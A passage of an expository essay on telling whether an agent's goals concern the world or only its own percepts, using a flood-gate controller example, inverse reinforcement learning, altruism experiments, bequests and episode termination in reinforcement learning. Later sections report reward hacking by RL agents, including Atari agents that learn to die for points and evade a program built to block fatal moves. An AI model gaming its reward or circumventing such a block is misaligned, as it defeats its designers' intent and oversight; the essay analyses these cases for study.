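This derivation still works when the history ends, as long as finished histories have a utility and the last action is recorded. Wyeth and Hutter's general utility functions can supply that utility. The history "closed the gate, then nothing" gets $0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 0 = 90$. Closing the gate partway and seeing 40 houses gets 40, and loading the fake picture and seeing 100 houses gets 0. A controller that maximised $V$ would therefore end itself to close the gate.

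A reader of *The Domain of Your Utility Function* objected that any world-based utility an agent can compute is really percept-based. The derivation makes this objection precise, but it also shows that percepts alone don't determine $V$, which depends on actions too.

Another reader was puzzled that de Blanc later advised Daniel Dewey on *Learning What to Value* (2011), which defines utility over an agent's interactions with its environment. De Blanc need not have changed his mind, because for a fixed prior, an agent with a utility function over histories can behave exactly like one that cares about the world. Dewey's agent is unsure which utility function is right and learns about it from its history. It scores a history by $\sum_u P(u \mid h)\,u(h)$, which averages over possible goals much as $V$ averages over possible worlds.

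Even a reward that the agent never perceives fits this pattern. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes agents that can only estimate their reward by experiments, which may be costly. If such an agent has a prior, its *expected* reward given its history is a function of what it has observed, even though the reward itself is not.

*Utility versus Reward function* proves a similar result for rewards that an agent collects step by step. If the agent will act a known, finite number of times, a designer can convert any utility function over worlds into a reward function over histories, or the reverse, without changing which policies are best. If the agent acts forever, the conversion from utility to reward can fail. For example, suppose the utility is 1 if the controller never opens the gate and 0 otherwise. The essay builds its rewards from the expected utility of following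 some fixed policy from now on. If that policy is certain to open the gate eventually, the expected utility is always 0, so every reward is 0 and the controller has no reason to keep the gate shut. $V$ doesn't have this problem because it scores the complete history.

### When the derivation fails

The policy's probability cancels only if the policy is connected to the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose a second controller running the same program operates a gate upstream. Compare a cautious policy, which closes the gate when the gauge reads high, with a relaxed one, which never closes it. Today, the gauge reads low at our gate and high upstream. Our controller does nothing under either policy, so its history is the same. But the cautious policy saves 100 houses upstream, while the relaxed one saves none. The expected number of houses saved therefore depends on the policy as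 well as the history, so no function of the history alone can replace $U$.

A leak could have a similar effect. If rising water seeped into the controller's circuits before reaching the gauge and made the controller more likely to close the gate, the controller's action would be evidence of a flood that its percepts hadn't shown.

The agent must also calculate its expectations exactly. *Utility versus Reward function* establishes its equivalences only for "logically omniscient" agents, which know everything that follows from their beliefs. A real controller with a few seconds to decide might misjudge what a history implies about the houses, and so depart from $V$. Each $V$ is also specific to one prior, so an experimenter who could rewrite the controller's prior directly might be able to tell the two objectives apart.

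### A picture with two values

With only options A, B and C, the observer can't even exclude an objective about percepts alone. Each option leads to a different percept: nothing, 40 houses or 100 houses. A function that assigned these percepts values of 90, 40 and 0, respectively, would rank the options in the same order as a count of houses saved. This objective would fit the choices, though it would be strange because it gives the sight of a saved town the lowest value.

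Suppose the controller has two more options. Option D opens a relief channel and saves all 100 houses, and the camera then shows exactly the picture that C would fake. In option E, the controller switches itself off and leaves the gate open.

| Option | Houses saved on average | What the controller sees | $V$ of its history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: close the gate and end | 90 | Nothing | 90 |
| B: close it partway and stay on | 40 | 40 houses | 40 |
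| C: fake the picture | 0 | 100 houses | 0 |
| D: open the relief channel | 100 | 100 houses | 100 |
| E: switch off, gate open | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

A function of percepts alone gives the picture of 100 houses a single value, so it cannot value that picture at both 0 and 100. Because C and D both produce that picture, a controller with such an objective must rank both above B if it prefers the picture of 100 houses to the picture of 40, and both below B if it prefers the picture of 40. A controller that strictly ranks D above B and B above C therefore has some other objective.

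The same argument applies to A and E. If the controller prefers A to B and B to E, no value it places on death can explain its choices, because it ends in both A and E. This removes one of the main weaknesses of the inference from self-ending choices, provided the controller expects no percepts after A or E and perceives the same things just before it ends in each.

The controller would have to submit its whole ranking at once. A hidden draw could then pick two of the options, and the experimenters would carry out whichever one the controller had ranked higher. If they offered the pairs separately, each offer would itself be a percept, and a function of percepts could value the picture at 0 after an offer of C and at 100 after an offer of D.

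Some of de Blanc's readers argued about a similar trick. They imagined a traveller who prefers Alaska to Boston, Boston to California, and California to Alaska. One reader said that a utility function could describe this traveller if the value of each place depended on where the traveller was. Another replied that this replaced the traveller's preferences with different ones.

A function of both actions and percepts can give C and D different values without any special construction. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes the ability to include actions in a goal as the main advantage of such functions over ordinary rewards.

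Whether $V$ counts as percept-based depends on whether the agent perceives its own actions. If the controller receives a log of its commands, C and D no longer produce the same percepts, so the test requires the experimenter to withhold the log. This is much harder to arrange with people, because someone who fakes a result usually remembers doing it and may prefer a real result only because the memory of faking it would be unpleasant.

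### Is V a different objective?

According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, most people who wrote about utility before the early twentieth century thought of it as a psychological quantity, often pleasure minus pain. On that view, we can ask which quantity is in the agent's head. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, explain why we can't answer this question from the numbers themselves. A utility of 4.3 gets its meaning only from the preferences it helps to represent, so two utility functions mean the same thing if they give the same preference ordering. By this standard, $U$ and $V$ are two ways of writing down one goal, at least while the prior stays fixed.

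Behavioural accounts of goals lead to the same conclusion. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a definition on which an agent is directed towards a goal to the extent that supposing it optimises for that goal predicts its behaviour. $U$ and $V$ give equally good predictions, so on this definition the agent is equally directed towards both. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly notes that many different attributions of belief may yield identical predictions, and that there may be no fact about which of those beliefs a system "really" has.

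On a representational account, having a goal means having an internal state that represents it, so two agents that always behave alike can still have different goals. Abel and Ho also describe goals this way, and they emphasise that goals combine with new knowledge. They give the example of a rat that has learned to run to water in a maze. If an experimenter moves the water and the rat stops visiting the old place after little further training, psychologists take this as evidence that it had a goal rather than a habit.

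An experiment like this can't separate $U$ from $V$, because whatever an agent learns through its percepts becomes part of its history. If the controller reads a report that the gate is cracked, $V$ assigns a low value to "read the report, closed the gate, then nothing". The experiment would detect a controller that closed the gate out of habit, but not one that maximised $V$.

A better reason to think the controller uses $U$ is that a table of $V$ would be enormous. With three possible actions and ten possible percepts an hour, a single day has $30^{24}$ possible histories, or about $3 \times 10^{35}$. No controller could store a separate value for each, so it would need a compact rule. The obvious one is to estimate how many houses are standing in each possible world and take the average. A controller that did this would be using $U$, and $V$ would only restate its goal.

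But there may be other compact rules. Engineers might train a network on thousands of old logs, each with a score for how well the controller had done, until the network could score new logs accurately. The network might never represent a house, or anything else outside the log. $V$ would then be a real alternative to $U$, and we would have to examine the network's internals to find out which was the better description.

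Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to do this with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to move through a small grid to a goal square. When it needed a key to unlock a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. An observer who saw only those moves might have thought the model wanted keys.

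Arghal and colleagues then trained classifiers to read the model's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the grid, including approximate positions for the model and the goal, and found that the model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. This is some evidence that the model wasn't just following a list of responses. It doesn't show whether the model's goal was about the grid or the text describing it, because the text showed the whole grid, so each state had its own description.

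Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining an agent's internals can settle such questions. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then used a classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode their goals directly. However, these networks only sorted points into groups, which didn't involve planning or modeling a world, so the result is weak evidence about systems that do plan and model the world.

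Their philosophical objection is harder to answer. A mouse can learn to find cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow, so its surroundings help determine its goal. Similarly, the controller might represent only grey rectangles beside a river. Whether it wants houses or pictures of houses might then depend partly on what the rectangles are connected to, and we couldn't tell from its circuits alone.

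### How many objectives fit the same choices

$V$ is one example of a general problem. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include some trivial ones. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal if the reward is always zero. Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward function under which the observed policy does much better than other policies. This method selects one of the functions that fit, but it may select the wrong one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward.

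Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which reward functions are consistent with various kinds of data. One change to a reward function that never alters the best policies is *potential shaping*, which gives the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back, adjusted for the delay, when the agent leaves. The bonus must be zero for a state that ends the task, because the agent never leaves that state and would keep the bonus.

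Another change, which Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. The ordinary controller values option A at 100 if the gate holds and 0 if it buckles. Imagine a perverse controller that assigns 80 if the gate holds and 180 if it buckles. With nine chances in ten that the gate holds, it values A at

$$0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 180 = 90$$

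so if it agrees with the ordinary controller about everything else, it makes all the same choices. It would sacrifice itself to close the gate while preferring that the gate should fail.

The two controllers agree only because the gate is very likely to hold. Skalse and colleagues prove that if this kind of redistribution can't be detected from the data, a reward function that fits perfectly in one environment can be almost arbitrarily wrong in another where actions have different probabilities of success. They suggest combining data from several environments. According to Arghal and colleagues, experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent always acts optimally, everything is observable, the agent generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments. They doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions.

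An observer who knows an agent's goal may also be unable to predict its choices, because the agent's beliefs are hidden. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has learned that treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Its model of how the treatments interact with blood pressure fits all the data. Then doctors give every patient a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. One model that fits the data predicts success rates of 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0. Another fits equally well but predicts 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. The AI will keep choosing treatment 1 if it has learned the first model and switch to treatment 0 if it has learned the second, and an observer can't tell from its past behaviour which one it has learned.

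Observers usually have to infer an agent's beliefs and goals together. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that we can at least assume an animal wants things like food, safety and a mate. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals.

### What simplicity can and can't settle

The usual advice is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this doesn't work if we also don't know how rational the agent is. They describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy. Any reward function then fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. Four descriptions of the controller show how bad this is:

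- It wants to save houses and plans well.
- It wants to flood houses and always chooses the worst plan for doing so.
- It wants nothing and simply acts this way.
- It wants to perform exactly the actions it performs.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and goal that together fit the agent's behavior are enough to calculate its policy. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into the description "wants nothing and simply acts this way", so that description is always close to the shortest. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes very little code and leaves the policy unchanged, so simplicity barely distinguishes a competent rescuer from an incompetent vandal.

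The problem is worse for humans because a realistic description of us has to specify our many biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate. That description is therefore probably much longer than the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must understand one another by sharing assumptions about what is rational and what others are likely to want, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

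Assuming that the controller maximises expected utility rules out the vandal, but not the controller that wants to perform its own actions. As one of de Blanc's readers noticed, any policy maximises a utility function that rewards following it. Such a utility function doesn't explain the policy, because it already contains a copy of it.

Simplicity is more useful once we have made that assumption. The function that assigned 90 to nothing, 40 to a picture of 40 houses and 0 to a picture of 100 looks contrived, and so does the perverse controller's preference for a broken gate. $V$ is much harder to dismiss as contrived, because "the expected number of houses saved, given the history" is only a few words longer than "the number of houses saved".

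The result also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that changing the language can change program lengths by an arbitrarily large constant, and that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. In a language with built-in terms for pixels but none for houses, a rule about pictures could be far shorter than a rule about the town. An observer who relied on simplicity would then favour the percept-based explanation until the controller ranked D above B and B above C.

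## What people do when they will never learn the result

Psychologists have given people choices whose outcomes they would never learn, such as whether to donate money without hearing how it was used, mostly to find out why we help people we feel sorry for.

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson has long defended the *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, which holds that feeling empathy for someone in need makes us want to help that person for their own sake. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) use "empathy" for feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness, as distinct from personal distress, which is feeling upset or anxious oneself. People who feel more empathy help more, but researchers disagree about what they want when they help.

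Batson and Shaw illustrate their method with an office story. Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly attentive to Frank, who is homely but well off, and he wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Frank could not infer her goal from her attentiveness while he was her only way to get to the concert, but he could once she had another way to get there.

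In 1989, K. D. Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed that an empathic witness helps "in order to be happy". Under their *empathic-joy hypothesis*, the helper looks forward to sharing the other person's relief. The joy doesn't depend on who brings the relief, so evidence that people aren't helping for praise doesn't count against the hypothesis. Someone who helps for this joy has a percept-based objective, so they should have no reason to help if they will never learn the result.

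### Withholding the news

Smith and his colleagues tried to make some participants feel low empathy for a person in need and others feel high empathy. They told only some participants in each group to expect news of how their help had worked. If helpers want empathic joy, high-empathy participants should help more than low-empathy ones only when they expect news. If helpers want the other person to be better off, high-empathy participants should help more whether or not they expect news.

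According to Batson and Shaw, the high-empathy group helped more in both cases, as the empathy-altruism hypothesis predicts. But a manipulation check, which tests whether a procedure changed what it was meant to change, had failed, so Smith and his colleagues set the comparison aside. They regrouped the participants by subtracting each person's self-reported distress from their self-reported empathy and dividing the sample at the median. In the regrouped data, empathy made no difference to helping when participants expected no news, as the empathic-joy hypothesis predicts.

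Both analyses have problems. If the instructions didn't produce the intended difference in empathy, the original comparison is weak evidence about empathy. But regrouping people by their own reports loses the benefit of random assignment, because those who report more sympathy than distress may differ from the rest in other ways. Batson and Shaw also doubt that the difference between the two reports was a valid measure in this procedure. They think the results slightly favour altruism, but they have little confidence in that and conclude that the joy hypothesis needed more testing.

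*Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (Batson, Batson, Slingsby and colleagues, 1991) reported three more experiments. In one, participants could help a young woman in need, but only some expected to hear whether she had improved. The results again fitted the empathy-altruism hypothesis rather than empathic joy. The two teams' main comparisons therefore agree, and the conflict comes from the regrouped data.

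In the other two experiments, participants couldn't help. They heard an interview with someone in need, and supposed experts told them that the chance of a substantial improvement by a second interview was 20%, 50% or 80%. They then chose between hearing that second interview and hearing one with somebody else.

Let $p$ be that chance, $j$ the joy of hearing good news and $s$ the sadness of hearing bad news. For someone who listens only for the joy, the second interview is worth

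$$p\,j - (1-p)\,s$$

If $j$ and $s$ are both 10, this comes to −6 at 20%, 0 at 50% and 6 at 80%. Someone seeking joy should therefore want to listen more as the odds improve. High-empathy participants showed no such trend, though they chose to hear from the same person more often than low-empathy participants did. Low-empathy participants showed a weak sign of the trend, so they may have been the ones listening in the hope of good news.

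This is hard to explain as a search for pleasant news. But wanting to know how someone is getting on is still a wish about what one will learn, and even bad news can end unpleasant suspense. The experiment in which participants could help without hearing back is better evidence of a world-based objective. Even there, withholding the news only kept participants from learning the result later. Those who helped still knew they had helped and could picture the young woman's relief.

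### Leaving the room

People might also help someone who is suffering because the sight upsets them and they want it to end. They could end it by leaving instead, and Batson's best-known experiments gave participants that option.

In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (Batson, Duncan, Ackerman and colleagues, 1981), 44 female students watched another young woman receive electric shocks and could then choose to take the remaining shocks in her place. Some had to keep watching if they refused, while others could refuse and stop watching. The researchers also varied empathy, in one version by making participants believe that the victim, "Elaine", was either similar to them or different.

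If participants only wanted to end their own distress, an easy exit should have reduced helping at every level of empathy. *Key Theory & Studies* (Themantic Education, 2023) reports that, with an easy exit, 18% of those who thought Elaine was unlike them offered to swap, compared with 91% of those who thought she was like them. When the exit was difficult, about three in five of the "unlike" group offered. The easy-exit percentages fit groups of eleven, which would mean that two people offered in one group and ten in the other. The sample is small, but if similarity made no difference, a gap this large in that direction would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times.

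Batson and Shaw count more than half a dozen experiments with this design and say that an easy exit reduced helping only among people who felt mainly distress. Helping also required a real sacrifice, since the participants were volunteering for electric shocks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* points out, however, that empathic participants might expect to keep thinking about Elaine after leaving, in which case helping would be their only escape. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easy participants thought it would be to stop thinking about the victim. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants thought it would be easy.

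Guilt is another unpleasant experience that helping could prevent. To test whether people help to avoid it, Batson and his colleagues told participants that they could take a peer's shocks only if they passed a qualifying task, which was either easy or so hard that most people failed. Anyone worried about guilt could volunteer for the hard version, make little effort and blame the task. Low-empathy participants did worse on the hard version than on the easy one, but high-empathy participants did better, which suggests that the high-empathy group really wanted to qualify. Volunteering and failing would have been enough to avoid guilt, but the peer would still have received the shocks.

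The encyclopedia calls this research programme compelling but not conclusive. Most of the experiments were small, though a 2018 study by McAuliffe and colleagues, with 680 online participants, clearly confirmed that empathy goes with helping. That result strengthens the evidence for the pattern but doesn't show which motive produces it. Another critique is that empathy blurs the boundary between oneself and the other person, so the helper is helping a kind of extended self. The usual evidence is that people who feel empathy choose more heavily overlapping circles to represent the relationship, or say "we" more readily. But as the encyclopedia notes, people can feel close to someone without believing that they are literally that person, and only that belief would make the help self-interested.

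The encyclopedia suggests divine punishment as a rival explanation that hasn't been tested. Experimenters can promise that nobody will find out who refused to help, but participants who believe in an all-seeing God will still expect God to know. Believers may also expect to learn the result in an afterlife, whatever experimenters tell them.

### Giving that changes nothing

Psychologists usually ask whether helpers want the other person's relief or some experience of their own, while economists have focused on whether donors care about what the recipient gets or about their own part in providing it. In James Andreoni's model, a donor keeps an amount $x$ and gives $g$, and the charity receives $G$ in total. A *pure altruist* cares about $x$ and $G$, so a dollar from somebody else is as good as a dollar of their own. A donor motivated by *warm glow*, the satisfaction of giving, cares about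 $x$ and $g$. An *impure altruist* cares about all three.

Both motives are usually reasons to give more, because a larger gift raises both $g$ and $G$. Crumpler and Grossman (2008) separated them in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving* by holding the total fixed. Each participant chose one of ten charities, which was to receive \$10 from the experimenters, and then got \$10 to divide between themselves and the charity. For every dollar a participant gave, the experimenters gave a dollar less, so the charity received \$10 however much the participant gave. In the last of six sessions, both amounts were \$15.

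This is a human version of emptying the town to see whether the flood-gate controller still closes the gate. Giving did not benefit the charity, so a pure altruist should keep everything. Of the 102 participants who showed they understood the rules, 56.9% gave something, and the average gift across all 102 was just over 20% of their money. Those who gave therefore gave roughly 37% on average.

Some of this giving may have come from confusion rather than warm glow, since giving was the only mistake a confused participant could make. To address this, Crumpler and Grossman excluded people who later answered a question about the rules wrongly, and in the last four sessions they also added a short quiz before the decision. The quiz seems to have mattered. Among participants who understood the rules, 77% gave in the sessions without it, and 51% still gave in the sessions with it.

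Another possibility is that participants were being kind to the experimenters, who saved a dollar for every dollar given. *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving* (2011) describes a follow-up that measured this kindness separately by making the experimenters the recipients. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* (Gęsiarz and Crockett, 2015) reports that the effect was smaller but still present after correcting for this kindness.

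Crumpler and Grossman also describe a 2005 experiment in which participants could change the charity's total, but their giving depended on whose money the charity's share seemed to be. Participants started with either \$18 for themselves and \$2 for a charity, or \$15 and \$5, and could give more. In one version, the experimenters said that the charity's share came from a tax on an original \$20. Participants in this version gave \$3 less when the tax was \$3 higher. When the experimenters presented the same starting amounts without mentioning a tax, participants gave just as much with the larger charity share as with the smaller one. Someone who cared only about the charity's total should have treated the two versions alike.

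### How much of giving is warm glow?

To estimate how much each motive contributes, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, needed donors whose gifts made a real difference. They paired each of 85 students with a different child whose home had been badly damaged by fire. A foundation would contribute a fixed sum towards books for the child, the student could add to it, and nobody else would provide any. The American Red Cross would deliver the books just after the fire. Each student decided how much to give under six combinations of foundation money and personal money, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen decision.

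Suppose a pure altruist has \$46, the foundation is giving \$4, and she wants the child to have \$25 worth of books. She gives \$21. If \$6 is moved from her to the foundation, so that she has \$40 and it gives \$10, she gives \$15 to keep the total at \$25. Her gift falls by the same \$6, which economists call complete *crowd-out*. A donor who cared only about warm glow, and always gave half her money, would cut her gift from \$23 to \$20, a crowd-out of 50%.

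When the foundation's contribution started at \$4, crowd-out was 97%, statistically indistinguishable from complete. A \$6 shift reduced the average gift by about \$5.80. When the contribution started at \$28, crowd-out fell to 82%, or about \$4.90 for the same shift. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues had predicted such a fall, because another book matters less to a child who already has many, while the satisfaction of giving doesn't depend on how many the child has. An experimenter who measured crowd-out only at the lower level would have concluded that these students were pure altruists.

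To measure the strength of the two motives, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues fitted the utility function

$$U = (1-\alpha-\beta)\ln x + \alpha \ln G + \beta \ln g$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the child's total and $\beta$ the weight on the donor's own gift. For the group as a whole, they estimated $\alpha$ at 0.594 and $\beta$ at 0.021. They also fitted the function to each student separately, and classed 37 of the 85 as pure altruists, 33 as impure altruists and 8 as motivated only by warm glow. The remaining seven gave all or nothing too often for an estimate.

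These figures don't fit easily with Crumpler and Grossman's. If $G$ is fixed, the utility function above is highest when the donor gives a share $\beta/(1-\alpha)$ of their money, which with the group estimates is

$$\frac{0.021}{1-0.594} \approx 5\%$$

Crumpler and Grossman's participants gave about four times that. The group estimate may hide a minority with much stronger warm glow, since warm glow made up only 2.6% of the median student's total concern for giving but 21% on average. Kindness to the experimenters may also explain some of the gap, and there is no reason to expect students to feel the same about children whose homes have burned and the YMCA.

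The estimates also imply that a donor's motive depends on how much other people give. Once others had provided about \$62 worth of books, a typical student with \$40 to spend would give an additional dollar purely for warm glow. Most charities receive far more than \$62, so a donor to a large charity could care a great deal about famine victims and still give the last dollar of the donation only for the satisfaction of giving.

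"Pure altruist" means less in this literature than it sounds. Varying the foundation's gift separates concern for the total the child receives from concern for one's own contribution, but it doesn't separate concern for the total from concern for one's belief about it. Every student knew what total the child would receive, so one who only wanted to *believe* that the child had plenty of books would have made the same choices as one who wanted the child to have them.

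### Valuing the act itself

Warm glow can mean two different things. One donor gives because giving feels good. Her objective is percept-based, and because the feeling comes when she hands over the money, she will give whether or not she expects to learn the result. Another donor gives a tenth of her income because she thinks a decent person does, and she takes no pleasure in it. She values the act itself, rather than its result or her experience of it. Both donors care about $g$, so the economists' utility function doesn't distinguish between them.

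Anonymity doesn't separate the two motives either. Crumpler and Grossman identified participants only by code numbers, which made it hard for anyone to admire a particular donor. But *It's not you (well, it is a bit you), it's me* distinguishes the image we present to others from the one we have of ourselves, and notes a theory that people partly learn what they are like by watching what they do. On that theory, a donor who gives in secret may be seeking evidence that she is generous, in which case she wants a percept of her own action.

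Batson uses the term *principlism* for acting with the ultimate goal of upholding a moral principle, such as justice. He says there is no clear evidence that anyone has such a goal, and none that rules it out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the range of alternatives is much wider, because people may want to comply with many kinds of norms they learned from their culture. Gęsiarz and Crockett add that some helping may have no goal at all. People can keep helping out of habit because others once rewarded them for it, and evolution may have built in some helpful responses.

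Some experiments suggest that empathic helpers, at least, care about more than doing their part. In one that Batson and Shaw describe, participants expected to be able to spare someone electric shocks without giving anything up themselves. For some, chance then removed either the opportunity to help or the threat of shocks. High-empathy participants' moods improved whenever the other person was spared, even if the participants had played no part in it. In *Mood Effects of Unsuccessful Helping*, Batson and Weeks (1996) found that high-empathy participants who tried to help and failed felt worse afterwards, even when the failure was excusable. Someone who only wanted to have done the right thing would have had little reason to feel worse after an excusable failure.

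Both experiments, though, told people the result and then measured how they felt, and someone seeking empathic joy would react the same way. Withholding the result weakens the case that people give for empathic joy, but it doesn't test whether they value giving itself. Telling them the result weakens the case that they value giving itself, but doesn't count against empathic joy.

### Leaving money to heirs

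Wills are evidence from outside the laboratory, and they usually involve far more than \$10. A person who leaves money to their children gives up some spending of their own and won't be alive to see the children spend it.

Kopczuk and Lupton (2007), in *To Leave or Not to Leave*, estimate that about three-quarters of elderly single people have a *bequest motive*, which they define as a desire to die with positive net worth. The data didn't record who had this motive, so they used a model of how people spend over their lives to infer which households were probably holding money back. They estimated that households with the motive spend about 25% less on average. In a 2004 draft, they estimated the share with a motive at 70%, and the reduction in spending at \$4,000 to \$9,000 a year for those whose motive affected their spending.

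The size of an estate doesn't reliably show what its owner wanted. Kopczuk and Lupton expect the people in their sample to leave about four-fifths of their net wealth to others, but attribute only about half of that to a bequest motive. For every \$100 they own, they will leave around \$40 because of that motive and another \$40 that they would have left without one. *Precautionary saving* can explain the second \$40. A widow of 75 doesn't know whether she will need to pay for two more years or twenty-five, perhaps including nursing home care. If she saves for twenty-five and dies after two, her children inherit a large sum that she was keeping for herself.

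The deliberate half doesn't have to come from concern for the heirs either. Parents may use the prospect of an inheritance to get visits, phone calls and care while they are alive. A will that the heirs didn't know about would be better evidence of that concern, because they couldn't have been attentive in return for money they didn't expect.

A secret will could still reflect warm glow. Economists often model this as satisfaction from the amount left, and they have to decide whether the parent counts that amount before or after tax. A parent who cares about what the children receive should count it after tax. One who values handing over a large estate might count it before tax, and so have no reason to change plans if the government took a bigger share. Even a parent who did respond to the tax might do so for the comfort of thinking, while still alive, that the children will be well provided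 for.

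## Reinforcement learning agents and the end of an episode

Unlike a person, a reinforcement learning agent can make a self-ending choice thousands of times and learn from it. Its training usually consists of *episodes*, such as one game or one simulated flood. When an episode ends, the simulator resets, but the program that learns survives and starts the next episode. Nothing that happens after an episode ends counts towards its score, and the learning algorithm has to give the ending a value.

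### The zero at the end

Many algorithms keep an estimate $v(s)$ of the total reward still to come from each state $s$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After an action brings a reward $r$ and leads to a new state $s'$, the algorithm moves its estimate for the old state towards a target $y$:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ends} \\ r + \gamma\, v(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

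When the episode ends, the algorithm adds nothing for future rewards. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli et al., 2017) points out that this is equivalent to sending the agent to a state that it can never leave and where every reward is zero. AIXI's definition implicitly includes the same zero. In both cases, ending looks bad to the agent if the remaining rewards are positive and good if they are negative.

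Suppose a designer wants a simulated car to reach its destination quickly. The car loses 1 point per step, gets 5 points for arriving, and loses 10 points if it crashes, which ends the episode. The destination is 20 steps away. Ignoring the discount, driving there is worth $5 - 20 = -15$ and crashing at once is worth $-10$, so the best policy is to crash. For a route of $n$ steps, driving is better only if

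$$5 - n > -10$$

which means fewer than 15 steps. The same car would therefore drive sensibly from 10 steps away and crash from 20. Someone who tested it only on short routes would think that it had learned to avoid crashes.

The designer might replace the penalty with a small bonus of 0.1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, driving straight to the destination is then worth about 6, but circling forever is worth $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$, so the car never arrives.

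A crash that ends the car's penalties is no evidence that the car values anything in the world. The same is true of AIXI's choice of death when its rewards are negative.

Agents can also learn to die when dying raises their score. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote that chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learn to get killed at a precise moment on the first level. The game then makes them repeat part of that level, where they score more than they would on the second level, which takes a long time to master. When Saunders and colleagues trained another program to block fatal moves, the agent eventually got around it by running along the top edge of the screen to the corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The game continues after the agent dies, so these deaths don't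 meet the second premise of the inference, and neither does the death of a soldier who expects heaven.

### Agents that copy an expert

The zero caused trouble for years in *imitation learning*, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert. In a common method, a second network called the *discriminator* estimates the probability $D$ that each move came from the expert, and the agent gets more reward for moves with a higher $D$. Some researchers used the reward $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and others used $\log D$, which is never positive.

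Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, give an example of this with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy takes a detour, going from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.3 for the step from 1 to 2, about 0.48 for the step to the goal, and about 0 for the step backwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total discounted reward is about 0.77 for the expert's route and about 1.06 for the detour. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore prefer the detour to copying the expert.

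If every reward is positive, an agent can gain by putting off the end of the episode, which is called *survival bias*. This bias can also make an agent look more skilful than its training warrants. Kostrikov and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, with a discriminator that had learned nothing and output 0.5 for every move. Hopper therefore received the same positive reward at each step and no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright earned reward and was also much of the task.

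The opposite bias appears when rewards are negative. Early in training, a discriminator can easily tell the agent's behavior from an expert's, so even a reward formula that allows both signs gives mostly penalties. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then often end episodes early to avoid further penalties instead of imitating the expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this *termination bias* and traces both biases to the implicit reward of zero after an episode ends.

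The remedy in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* is to let the discriminator learn a reward $r_a$ for the state after the end. If the agent's last action brings a reward $r$, ending is then worth

$$r + \frac{\gamma\, r_a}{1-\gamma}$$

so the algorithm can learn from the expert whether ending is desirable. With this change, a simulated robot arm quickly learned to imitate human demonstrators on tasks where the uncorrected method had failed completely.

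With this remedy, all endings lead to the same state. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* notes that this can hinder learning when only some endings complete the task. A flood-gate controller trained this way would get the same $r_a$ whether it ended the episode by closing the gate or by switching itself off with the gate open. Only the reward for its last action could distinguish the two endings.

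### Deadlines

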